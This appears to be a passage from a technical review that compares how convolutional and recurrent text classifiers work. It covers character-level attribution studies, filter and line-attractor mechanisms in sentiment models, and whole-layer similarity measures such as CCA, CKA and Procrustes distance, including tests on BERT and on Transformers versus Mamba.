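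The two networks were about equally accurate. In Finnish the CNN scored 94.81% and the BiLSTM 95.13%, in Spanish 88.93% and 89.33%, and in Swedish 90.09% and 89.45%. Always choosing the most common value would have scored 82.20% in Finnish, 72.39% in Spanish and 69.79% in Swedish.

Before comparing attributions, the group tested the new CNN version of the method by adding an artificial character to the start of Spanish words, with probability $p$ if the word was singular and $1 - p$ if it was plural. At $p = 1$, when every singular word and no plural word had the character, the CNN classified every singular word correctly, and the artificial character was the top contributor each time. As $p$ fell towards 0.5, where the character carries no information, other letters became the main contributors. The method therefore identifies a single decisive character when there is one, which is easier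 than handling an ending whose letters matter only in combination.

The main comparison used words in which linguists had marked the letters that express each property, which gave 278 word-property pairs in Finnish, 340 in Spanish and 137 in Swedish. For each pair, all sets of letters as long as the marked segment were ranked by their contribution to the correct label, to see where the marked segment came.

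The top-ranked set of letters was the marked segment in at least half the pairs for almost every network and setting. When Godin and colleagues considered only runs of adjacent letters, the marked segment was among the top two in 76% to 93% of pairs, across both networks and all three languages. When they allowed any set of letters, the figure was more than 67% in Spanish and Swedish and more than 50% in Finnish.

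These rates are far above chance. A ten-letter word has 9 pairs of adjacent letters and 45 pairs in all, so two random guesses would find a two-letter ending 22% of the time if only adjacent pairs were allowed and 4% if any pair were. However, the rates measure how well each network agrees with linguists, not how well the networks agree with each other. If each network ranks the marked segment in its top two in at least 76% of cases, both must do so in at least 52% of the same cases, but the actual overlap could be higher. Most grammatical marks in these languages are endings, so a network that simply relied on the last few letters would do well.

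### Where the two networks differed

For some words, the networks reached the correct label from different letters. In the Finnish "olivat" ("were"), the CNN relied most on the i, which marks the past tense, while the BiLSTM relied most on the v. In the Swedish "kronor" (the plural of the currency), the CNN's top pair of letters was the plural ending "or", which came second for the BiLSTM, after k and r. In the Spanish "gratuita" ("free"), both networks relied mainly on the final a.

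Godin and colleagues also counted the sets that contributed most across all test words that each network labelled correctly. The table lists the most frequent sets for three labels. A dot marks a gap between letters, and # marks the end of the word.

| Label | Network | Top single letters | Top pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish past tense | BiLSTM | i 69%, t 22% | ti 13%, t·i 12%, v·t 9% |
| | CNN | i 71%, t 8% | ui 12%, si 11%, ti 11% |
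| Spanish feminine | BiLSTM | a 69%, i 16% | as 23%, a# 13%, ad 7% |
| | CNN | a 77%, ó 14% | a# 34%, as 20%, da 8% |
| Swedish plural | BiLSTM | n 25%, r 19% | na 13%, a·r 4%, or 3% |
| | CNN | n 21%, a 18% | rn 8%, na 5%, or 4% |

For every label, both networks had the same most frequent letter, and they differed mostly in the combinations of letters. For the Finnish past tense, the CNN often used "si", a common variant of the ending "i". The BiLSTM more often combined the "i" with letters from "vat", which often follows it but marks the third person plural rather than tense.

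The BiLSTM uses scattered letters more often than the CNN in pairs, but less often in sets of three. Among the four most frequent pairs for each label, four of the BiLSTM's twelve have a gap and none of the CNN's do. Among the sets of three, five of the CNN's twelve have gaps and only one of the BiLSTM's does. The models' designs might suggest that the BiLSTM would use scattered letters more in both cases, but the CNN can easily skip a letter because its widest filters cover six characters.

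Perhaps the best evidence of a shared pattern is a case where both networks differed from the linguists' annotation. The Swedish ending "na" marks definiteness (as in "the forces"), but it occurs only after certain plural endings, so it is a reliable clue to the plural. Both networks used this clue. They could not have learned it from the annotation, which Godin and colleagues applied only after training. They learned it from the training data, and any learner that exploits reliable endings would probably do the same.

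Godin and colleagues also examined Spanish words that end in a without being feminine, such as the verb "gusta" ("likes"). Of 243 such words, the CNN wrongly labelled 44 as feminine. The letters that counted towards "feminine" contributed about as much in these words as in the other 199. The letters that counted against it, such as the stem "gust" in "gusta", seemed to contribute more in the words that the CNN got right. Godin and colleagues concluded that the CNN uses negative evidence to outweigh the final a. This conclusion is tentative because the difference in negative contributions had a p-value of 0.070, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They did not check whether the BiLSTM does the same.

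### Phrase detectors in convolutional sentiment models

Researchers have also looked more closely at how each design classifies reviews, though in separate studies. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) examined one-layer CNNs like Kim's on reviews of films, electronics and businesses. It started from the usual view that filters detect phrases, or n-grams.

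Max-pooling returns a value for each filter even when no phrase in the review is a good match. Jacovi and colleagues therefore looked for a threshold for each filter that separates real detections from accidental ones. They assigned each filter to the class, positive or negative, that its output favours, and set its threshold at the lowest value above which the network's decision matched that class at least 75% of the time. When they changed all pooled values below the thresholds to zero, this removed about 44% of them and accuracy on film reviews rose slightly, so the removed values had evidently played little part in the decisions.

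A single filter can detect different kinds of phrases. One filter for positive business reviews responded both to phrases like "am so grateful" and to phrases beginning "go wrong". The second group usually expresses praise, because reviewers mostly write "can't go wrong".

Filters also penalise particular words. A width-3 filter's score is the sum of one score per word, which is the same split as the convolution step of contextual decomposition. For one filter trained on electronics reviews, the scores were:

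| Phrase | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.3 | 4.32 | 2.8 | 9.42 |
| is not good | 2.3 | −3.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

"Not" brings the phrase below the filter's threshold, although "good" still scores 2.8.

*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) casts some doubt on the importance of the maximum. In its experiments, performance changed erratically rather than declining steadily when networks pooled each filter's second-largest or a lower-ranked value, and the paper infers that larger values are not more important to the task. This need not contradict the thresholds, because Jacovi and colleagues removed values from networks already trained with ordinary max-pooling, whereas a network trained to use second-largest values could learn filters suited to them.

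### Running totals in recurrent sentiment models

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, studied LSTMs, GRUs and two other kinds of RNN on three sets of reviews. They searched each network for *fixed points*, states that barely change when the network receives an empty input:

$$\mathbf{h}^* \approx F(\mathbf{h}^*, \mathbf{0})$$

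where $F$ is the network's update. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, about 500 such points lay along a line, with positive reviews towards one end and negative reviews towards the other. Words such as "amazing" moved the state one way along the line and words such as "horrible" the other way, while neutral words hardly moved it. Because nearby states settle onto the line and then stay where they are, Maheswaranathan and colleagues call it a *line attractor*. The state's position on the line works as a running total of the evidence so far.

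To measure how long the total lasts, they approximated the update near each fixed point by a linear one. In a direction where each step multiplies the state by $\lambda$, a change shrinks to about 37% of its size after

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\ln |\lambda||}$$

words. With $\lambda = 0.5$ that takes 1.4 words, and with $\lambda = 0.999$ about 1,000. The slowest direction in the LSTM lasted about 1,000 words, the next two about 100, and most of the rest far less. The average review had about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry evidence from the beginning to the end.

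All four kinds of RNN had much the same arrangement on all three datasets, apart from an unstable oscillation in a simple RNN trained on Yelp. The linear approximation, however, had an error of about 10% per word. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran it over whole reviews, the errors accumulated and its accuracy fell well below the LSTM's. A running total also ignores word order, so it can't explain why the gated RNNs beat a model that only adds up a weight for each word (by 2.5 points for the GRU on Yelp). But on IMDB film reviews, the word-adding model scored higher than all four RNNs.

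*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) extended the account to more than two classes. With three news topics, the fixed points filled a triangle with one topic at each corner, and with four they filled a tetrahedron. In general, $N$ exclusive classes gave a shape of $N - 1$ dimensions, because the network needs only the relative scores. Star ratings are ordered, so fewer numbers suffice, and both three and five ratings gave a plane that roughly tracked sentiment and intensity. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) still presents the line and its higher-dimensional versions as the common mechanism of RNN text classifiers.

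Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes from a table of how often each word occurs in each class. Such a table does not depend on recurrence, and a CNN trained on the same three topics also needs only two relative scores to choose between them. Finding a triangle in the CNN's last layer would therefore be weak evidence that it works like an RNN.

### One negated sentence, two routes to the same label

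The running total does not explain negation, which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. They found that "not" pushes a GRU's state off the line, and while it is there, the next words have a different effect on the total. The displacement fades to about 37% of its initial size after 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 words in another. LSTMs handled negation similarly, but simple RNNs without gates barely handled it.

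Both networks might label "the film is not good" negative. In a CNN, the filter in the table above scores "is not good" at only 1.7, which is weak positive evidence, and the negative evidence has to come from another filter. One of Jacovi and colleagues' negative filters scored "did n't work" at 4.83, and a similar filter might give "is not good" the same score. If both filters have equal weight, the sentence would then come out negative by about 3.1.

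Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built a small artificial language in which "good" adds 1 to the total, but subtracts 1 immediately after "not". Their trained RNN followed these values, adding 1 for "good" when its state was on the line and subtracting 1 when "good" came right after "not".

| Word read | Position along the line | Displacement off the line |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0 | 0 |
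| is | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | 1 |
| good | −1 | partly faded |

The RNN's final position is negative, so it gives the same label as the CNN. Attribution could also give similar results for both networks, with "not good" as the decisive phrase. But the networks combine the two words differently. In the CNN's positive filter, "not" subtracts 3.4 whatever the next word is, so "is not bad" would also score low, and the network needs a separate filter to recognise it as mild praise. In the RNN, the same displacement reverses both "good" and "bad".

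Murdoch and colleagues provide some evidence that a trained LSTM reverses the sentiment of negated words in both directions, from positive to negative and from negative to positive. They measured the effect of a negation as the contribution of the whole phrase minus the contributions of its two parts. In the RNN sketch above, this score would be $-1 - 0 - 1 = -2$ for "not good". In their LSTM, the distribution of scores for phrases like "isn't very interesting" was clearly different from that for phrases like "isn't a bad film".

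The networks could also label a longer review differently from each other. If three sentences of praise come before the negated one, the RNN's total is $3 - 1 = 2$, which is positive. The CNN keeps only the best match for each filter, so praise after the first sentence adds nothing, and a strong response from the negative filter could still determine the label. As in Merrill's counting example, this difference comes partly from the pooling. An RNN that took the maximum of its states might work more like a set of detectors.

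On ordinary reviews, the two mechanisms may rarely give different answers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built a model without recurrence that adds up word weights and lets "not" and similar words change the weights of the words that follow. The model uses a convolution with an exponentially decaying filter to compute how far each effect has faded. On Yelp it scored 95.63%, compared with 93.57% for word weights alone and 95.84% for the GRU, so it recovered about 90% of the GRU's advantage. Since most of a negation's effect falls within a few words, short convolutional windows would catch much of it.

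### Approximate credit and hidden differences

The parts in contextual decomposition always add up to the network's output, but how the output is divided among them depends on conventions. In the "económicas" example, the a received 1.83 after ReLU. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always added the constant first, and under that rule the a would receive only 1.5. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out a related source of error in LSTMs, which is how credit is divided between a phrase and its interactions with other words. These interactions differ between a CNN and an LSTM, so the error may differ too. The BiLSTM's preference for the v in "olivat" could partly reflect how the method handles gates.

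Tests of the method on natural text don't settle this. Murdoch and colleagues found that the method's word scores for an LSTM correlated at 0.76 with the weights of a linear classifier on one dataset and at 0.52 on another. It was also the only one of five methods to score "favorite" as positive within "used to be my favorite". These results suggest the scores are sensible, but they compare the method with a different model and with human expectations, because nobody knows independently how the LSTM actually reached its decisions.

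Godin and colleagues also did not compare two CNNs, or two BiLSTMs, trained from different random starts. It is therefore unclear whether the differences on "olivat" and "kronor" come from architecture or would appear between any two networks with about 90% accuracy.

Even perfect attributions would reveal little about how a network encodes its input. The width-3 filter and its two recurrent equivalents in the earlier example are all linear, so each word's contribution is exact and is the same in all three networks, although their hidden vectors differ. Similarly, two networks that rely on the same letters may store them quite differently, and only a comparison of their activations can detect this.

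## Evidence from correlating whole layers

Researchers can also compare two networks' activation matrices directly and reduce the comparison to one number, which depends heavily on how they calculate it. Nobody seems to have published such a score for a CNN and an RNN trained on text. The nearest evidence comes from tests of the measures, a 2026 comparison of Transformers with state-space models, and a study of speech recognition.

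### The measures

As before, $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ hold two layers' activations for the same $n$ inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The formulas below assume that every column has a mean of zero.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, starts with the distance $D_{ij}$ between every pair of inputs in each network. It then correlates the two lists of distances:

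$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\left(D^X_{ij},\, D^Y_{ij}\right)$$

A representational similarity analysis (RSA) score is high if sentences that are far apart in one network are also far apart in the other. With Euclidean distances, rotating a network's activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves the score unchanged, but stretching them along a single direction can change it. Researchers can choose the distance and the type of correlation, and different choices can lead to different conclusions. For example, a few very distant pairs can dominate a Pearson correlation.

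*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on:

$$\rho_i = \max_{\mathbf{w}_i,\, \mathbf{w}'_i} \mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{w}_i,\ \mathbf{Y}\mathbf{w}'_i)$$

The usual score is the sum of the $\rho_i$, or of their squares, divided by the smaller of the two layers' widths. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer does not change the score, because the weights can undo the map.

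CCA gives every direction equal weight, however little the activations vary along it. Morcos and colleagues compared layers of image CNNs and LSTM language models at different points in training with the same layers at the end of training. Many of the correlations were still changing after the network's performance had levelled off. They took these unstable directions to be noise, which makes the mean correlation understate how much two networks share.

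CCA can also overstate similarity. The two linear RNNs discussed earlier compute the same width-3 filter, one with three units and the other with 900. Each of the three units is a linear function of the 900, so all three correlations and their mean are 1, even though the larger state holds far more information.

The problem is worst when a layer has more units than inputs, and Kornblith and colleagues proved such measures useless in that case. If a CNN and an LSTM each produce 300-unit vectors for 200 sentences, and each network's vectors are linearly independent, some invertible linear map turns one set into the other. CCA then gives a score of 1, whether or not the networks are trained. Adding inputs helps only gradually. For two unrelated 300-unit layers, the mean squared correlation is about $300/n$, or 0.3 with 1,000 sentences and 0.03 with 10,000.

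Two variants of CCA give less weight to minor directions. *SVCCA* (2017) introduced singular vector CCA, which reduces each matrix to its leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance) and applies CCA to those. It keeps enough components to account for a fixed share of the variance, typically 99%. A linear map then leaves the score unchanged only if the reduction still keeps the same subspace. Kornblith and colleagues tried several thresholds on image CNNs, but the method did not identify corresponding layers at any of them.

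Morcos and colleagues proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps every direction but takes a weighted mean:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle \mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{x}_j \rangle|$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the weighted sum $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{w}_i$ scaled to unit length, and $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the column of activations for unit $j$. Directions that account for more of the first network's activations get more weight. In a simulation with a known amount of shared structure, the plain mean fell sharply as the proportion of unshared directions grew, while PWCCA stayed roughly steady. But PWCCA's weights come from only one of the networks, so swapping the order of a CNN and an LSTM can change the score. The weights also depend on individual units, so rotating the first network's activations can change the score too.

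*Orthogonal Procrustes distance* allows only rotations and reflections. It is the squared error that remains after one has rotated the first matrix to fit the second as closely as possible:

$$d = \min_{\mathbf{R}^\top \mathbf{R} = \mathbf{I}} \|\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{X}\mathbf{R}\|_F^2 = \|\mathbf{X}\|_F^2 + \|\mathbf{Y}\|_F^2 - 2\,\|\mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{Y}\|_*$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of singular values. Researchers usually scale both matrices first so that each matrix's squared entries sum to 1. Multiplying a layer's activations by a constant then doesn't change the distance, which lies between 0 and 2. If the layers differ in width, researchers can add columns of zeros to the narrower layer's matrix. According to Gröger and colleagues, the distance has the same bias as CKA when layers are wide and there are few inputs.

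*Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA) adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other, then normalises the total:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|\mathbf{Y}^\top \mathbf{X}\|_F^2}{\|\mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{X}\|_F \, \|\mathbf{Y}^\top \mathbf{Y}\|_F}$$

The numerator can also be written as a sum over pairs of inputs, in which the inner product of two inputs in one network multiplies their inner product in the other. CKA is therefore a close relative of RSA, with inner products in place of distances. It too is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote it in terms of principal components:

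$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, \langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{v}_j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the first network's activations along its $i$-th component, and $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the pattern of that component across the inputs, scaled to unit length. $\mu_j$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are the same quantities for the second network. Two matching components contribute in proportion to the product of their variances. CCA gives the linear RNNs with three and 900 units a score of 1, but their CKA would be only about 0.05 if the word vectors were random and the filter's three weight vectors were orthogonal and equally long.

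*Mutual nearest neighbours* (m-KNN) is the only measure here that uses local structure alone. For each input, one finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network and calculates how many the two lists have in common:

$$\text{m-KNN} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

This score stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the distances, such as rotation or uniform scaling, but stretching one direction can change it. The score doesn't reflect the large-scale arrangement, so two networks that both group film reviews by genre could still have a high score even if they place the genres quite differently.

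### One strong shared direction

Suppose a CNN and an LSTM have both learned to classify reviews, and the activations of each vary along only two directions. One direction tracks how favourable the review is. It is the same in both networks and has a variance of 100. The other has a variance of 1 and is unrelated across the networks. In the CNN it might track whether the review mentions an actor, and in the LSTM whether it uses the past tense. Only the favourable direction contributes to the numerator of CKA:

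$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100 \times 100}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}\ \sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001} \approx 0.9999$$

Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance. The score then falls to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1 \times 1}{\sqrt{1 + 1}\ \sqrt{1 + 1}} = 0.5$$

The other measures give the following results for the same two networks. The RSA and m-KNN figures assume normally distributed activations. The m-KNN figures are approximate and also assume 10,000 inputs and ten neighbours.

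| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | Original activations | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, squared distances | rotation, uniform scaling | 0.9999 | 0.5 |
| Mean CCA | any invertible linear map | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | linear maps that preserve the kept subspace | 1 | 0.5 |
| PWCCA | uniform scaling | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is identical, 2 the maximum) | rotation, uniform scaling | 0.02 | 1 |
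| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling | 0.9999 | 0.5 |
| m-KNN | rotation, uniform scaling | about 0.1 | about 0.03 |

The m-KNN score is low because, with so many reviews, each one has many others that are almost equally favourable, and which of these are nearest depends on the unrelated direction. With fewer reviews, neighbours would lie further apart along the shared direction and the score would rise.

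Whether 0.9999 or 0.5 is the better description depends on the purpose of the comparison. The small direction hardly matters if the aim is to compare the main thing each network has learned. But a classifier's largest direction probably encodes the label, which any two accurate classifiers share. Kornblith and colleagues found a similar pattern in image CNNs that sort photographs into ten classes. In the pooled layer just before the output, two networks with different seeds shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions. For a two-class sentiment classifier, a CKA near 1 in the last layer might mean only that both networks have learned the task.

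One control is to compute CKA within each class and average the results. When Kornblith and colleagues did this for their image networks, the scores were close to those for all inputs together, so the class labels did not explain the similarity in that case. Even with this control, a high CKA does not show which features two models share, as *Unraveling Syntax* cautions.

Whitening the activations before computing CKA also biases the comparison. For layers of equal width, the result is exactly the mean squared correlation from CCA, so directions that contain only noise count as much as any others, and wide layers score high by chance.

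### Tests with BERT and other models

A good similarity measure should respond to differences that affect what a network can do, not to incidental ones. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) based tests on this idea in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, with versions of BERT as the text models.

They first compared BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network, so the seed had a larger effect than depth. CKA, by contrast, placed the two versions of layer 7 closer together than layers 7 and 4, or layers 7 and 10, of a single model. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers that were four or five apart.

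CKA did badly on a second test. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, until the layer's distance from the original exceeded the distance between models trained from different seeds. PWCCA reached this threshold after about 55% of the components were deleted, Procrustes distance after about 85%, and CKA only after 97%. With 97% deleted, a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

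Suppose two layers have the same principal components but different singular values, $a_i$ and $b_i$. Procrustes distance is then $\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2$, so every difference between the singular values increases it. CCA treats the layers as identical. CKA depends on the squares of the singular values, so the few largest ones determine nearly the whole score.

Ding and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They assembled sets of representations that varied in several ways, took the most accurate one in each set as a reference, and checked whether representations farther from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for text.

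| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and number of deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | entailment pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | entailment pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
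| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | entailment pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure. It was the best only on the antonym test but came close to the best on most of the others. No measure did well on the last two tests, so a CNN and an LSTM could score as highly similar on ordinary sentences and still differ considerably in how they handle antonyms or numbers.

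### Matching layers with a learned measure

*ContraSim* (Rahamim and Belinkov, 2023) applied Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test to BERT models with different seeds, using about 5,000 word vectors each from Penn Treebank and WikiText. PWCCA matched 38% of layers correctly on Penn Treebank and 55% on WikiText, while CKA matched 72% and 77%.

CKA does not outperform PWCCA as consistently as these figures suggest. Kornblith and colleagues compared the two measures on translation Transformers. PWCCA matched 87% to 96% of layers and linear CKA matched 74% to 96%, depending on where in the layer they took the activations. They used 75,804 word positions, about 15 times as many as Rahamim and Belinkov, which may be why CCA-based measures did so much better in their study.

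Rahamim and Belinkov's own similarity measure, ContraSim, is trained. A small network, the encoder, maps each representation to a new vector. Training pulls together the vectors from the same layer of different models and pushes apart those from different layers. The similarity score is the average inner product of the new vectors. ContraSim matched every layer correctly when the training and test words came from the same collection. It matched 94% of layers after training on WikiText and testing on Penn Treebank, and 85% the other way round. Versions trained only to pull vectors together matched less than 20%, so pushing different layers apart was essential.

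ContraSim's encoder was trained on pairs of matching layers and then tested on finding matching layers, which makes its perfect score less impressive. Training it this way on a CNN and an LSTM would also be hard, because nobody knows which of their layers correspond. One could instead train it to match the two networks' vectors for the same sentence, with a separate encoder for each network. But two flexible encoders might succeed even if the networks arranged sentences quite differently, so the score would reflect shared information more than shared geometry.

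The choice of measure can also reverse or remove a finding about which models are alike. BERT resembled image models more than GPT-2 did when measured by CKA, but the two were equally similar to the image models when measured by ContraSim.

### Results across many measures, and updates from 2025 and 2026

The broadest comparison is *RESI* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which covers 24 measures, 14 network designs and six tests on text, images and graphs. No measure was best everywhere, and the same was true in the 2025 version, which includes a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Two Procrustes measures that differ only in whether they first scale the matrices also gave substantially different results.

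One of the six tests directly concerns shared features. Klabunde and colleagues inserted artificial clues into the training data. For some groups of models, the clues always gave away the correct label, and for others they did so only sometimes or never. Models within a group should then rely on the same features and be more alike than models from different groups. For an image CNN, CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA separated the groups almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.99 out of 1. For BERT on film-review sentiment, the same measures scored 0.38, 0.43 and 0.32. Three measures based on nearest neighbours scored highest for BERT, at 0.64.

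The neighbour measures also did slightly better than CKA at predicting how much two BERT models' outputs differed. Their correlations were between 0.49 and 0.56, compared with 0.48 for CKA and 0.40 for Procrustes distance. The correlation for PWCCA was −0.32, so models with higher PWCCA similarity tended to differ more in their outputs. A high whole-layer score on text is therefore weak evidence that two networks rely on the same features. But all the text models in the benchmark are Transformers, and most tests use only the last layer. The rankings could be different for a CNN or an LSTM.

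The measures sometimes agree. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared RNNs of several designs on the same tasks, and SVCCA and CKA gave similar results on whether the networks' representations grouped by architecture.

Work from 2026 has concentrated on bias in small samples. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper on how to tell whether one language model derives from another, explains how CKA can be high for unrelated activations. With many units and few inputs, each input's inner product with itself is far larger than its inner product with any other input. Both networks' tables of inner products then have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike whatever the networks have learned. In the idealised case given earlier, two unrelated layers of 1,000 units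 would have a CKA of 0.91 on 100 inputs. A debiased version of CKA largely removed the similarity between unrelated random activations.

Debiasing works only for the measure it was designed for, and Gröger and colleagues point out that no equivalent exists for nearest-neighbour measures. Their shuffling method works with any measure. After they applied it, the representations of image and language models still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

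### Transformers and state-space models compared

In September 2026, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, used several of these measures to compare Transformers (Pythia and Falcon) with state-space models (Mamba and FalconMamba). They also examined Jamba2, a hybrid with both kinds of layer. They took the activations from the *residual stream*, the vector that each layer receives, adds something to and passes on. In both designs the update has the form

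$$\mathbf{x}_{l+1} = \mathbf{x}_l + \mathrm{block}_l(\mathbf{x}_l)$$

where the block is attention and a feed-forward network in a Transformer, and a short convolution and a recurrence in Mamba. The study therefore compares the vectors that pass between layers. It does not compare Mamba's recurrent state, which passes from word to word inside a block.

Their first result concerns how the activations spread out over about 500,000 tokens of general text. One measure they used, RankMe, gives an effective number of dimensions. It divides each singular value by the total to get shares $p_i$ and takes their entropy:

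$$\text{effective dimensions} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

Each review network in the example above has singular values in the ratio 10 to 1, so its two directions count as about 1.36 effective dimensions. In all but the final layers, the state-space models had more effective dimensions than Transformers of the same size, whose activations varied mostly along one direction. In Jamba2, each attention layer made the leading direction more dominant and the Mamba layers that followed gradually reduced its dominance, which suggests that attention causes the difference.

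This difference in spread had little effect on how much the models could encode. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained small networks to compress each layer's activations through a bottleneck, put the reconstructions back into the model and measured how much its predictions changed. A given bottleneck changed the predictions of both designs by similar amounts in every layer except Mamba's last, where the change was much larger. They also probed for facts such as a person's occupation or a country's official language. Limiting the probes to a few dimensions reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both designs, and so did removing the largest principal components. The Transformer's dominant direction evidently did not hold most of this information.

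The two designs' representations were much more similar for sentences about a single relation, such as genre or continent, than for general text. For each of 41 relations, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz collected sentences that state a fact and took the activations at the last token of the answer. Because one direction dominates a Transformer's activations, they whitened both models' activations before computing CKA. They based the whitening on general text, since whitening each relation separately would have removed the differences in variance they wanted to compare. The gap remained without whitening. In that case, when they matched each layer with its most similar counterpart, the average similarity was 0.78 within relations and 0.52 over general text.

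Individual tokens also had similar neighbours in the two designs. Across 10,000 tokens, the overlap between each token's ten nearest neighbours was high for layers at similar relative depths. The 7-billion-parameter pair, Falcon and FalconMamba, showed the same pattern. Stretching the space in one direction can change which tokens are nearest, so global linear transformations can affect the neighbour score, contrary to Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's description. The overlap is therefore evidence that the models' actual geometry is similar, without whitening or a fitted map.

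Versions of Pythia from various stages of training were compared with the finished Mamba to see when the similarity arises. After 5,000 steps, about 4% of training, Pythia was already as similar to Mamba in CKA and in token neighbourhoods as it was to its own final version. The spread of its activations didn't settle until about 25% of training. No intermediate versions of the other models were available, so it isn't known whether Mamba develops in the same order.

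### How far these results can be trusted, and for which networks

The evidence from token neighbourhoods seems stronger than that from relations. With ten neighbours and 10,000 tokens, unrelated models would share only about 0.1% of their neighbours. CKA's chance level within relations is much higher because the 1.4-billion-parameter models have 2,048 units in each layer. If a relation has 1,000 facts and the activations vary equally in all directions, two unrelated layers would score about 0.67. Real activations are less evenly spread, especially without whitening, so the true bias is probably smaller. But the smaller sample within each relation could still account for part of the gap between relations and general text. Shuffling the facts within each relation would show how much of the gap comes from sample size.

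Word identity may also contribute to both results. In the continent relation, for instance, many sentences have "Europe" as the answer. Two models that merely keep occurrences of the same word close together would agree on much of the arrangement, even if they treated context quite differently. Similarly, in general text, a token's nearest neighbour may be the same word in another sentence. Allowing only different words as neighbours would separate this effect from agreement about meaning. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also note that their analysis is mostly correlational, so it does not show that the models use the shared structure to produce their outputs.

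The result is hard to extend to older CNNs and LSTMs. Pythia and Mamba both learned to predict the next token, used the same tokeniser and had a residual stream. Kim's CNN and a standard LSTM have no residual stream. Mamba's nearest equivalent to an LSTM's hidden state is its recurrent state, which this study left out. The omission could matter, since Wagh and Singh's probes gave different results for Mamba's raw state and its outputs.

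### The missing comparison of CNNs and RNNs on text

Existing whole-layer studies have not compared convolutional text models with recurrent ones. Morcos and colleagues studied image CNNs and LSTM language models, but did not compare them with each other. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (2018) compared two recurrent networks, an LSTM language model and an LSTM that assigns tags to words. Wu and colleagues studied only recurrent models and Transformers.

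The closest work is on speech rather than text. In *Insights on Neural Representations for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Ollerenshaw, Jalal and Hain (2021) trained convolutional, LSTM and Transformer models on the same 300 hours of transcribed speech. They used SVCCA and CKA to track how each model's layers settled during training. The CNN's first three layers settled together at about epoch 17, and its deeper layers settled slightly later. The LSTM also settled from the bottom up, at about epoch 22. The Transformer was less regular, and its deeper layers still fluctuated after 80 epochs.

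These results show when each model's layers stop changing, but not whether the models end up with similar representations. Ollerenshaw and colleagues report no score between the CNN and the LSTM. Their convolutional model also isn't purely convolutional, because its encoder feeds an LSTM decoder. They compared layers on only 100 frames of speech, which is few for measures so sensitive to sample size. They also stretched narrower layers to match wider ones by interpolating between neighbouring units. Neither measure needs layers of equal width, and interpolation treats the order of the units as meaningful, which it isn't in an LSTM.

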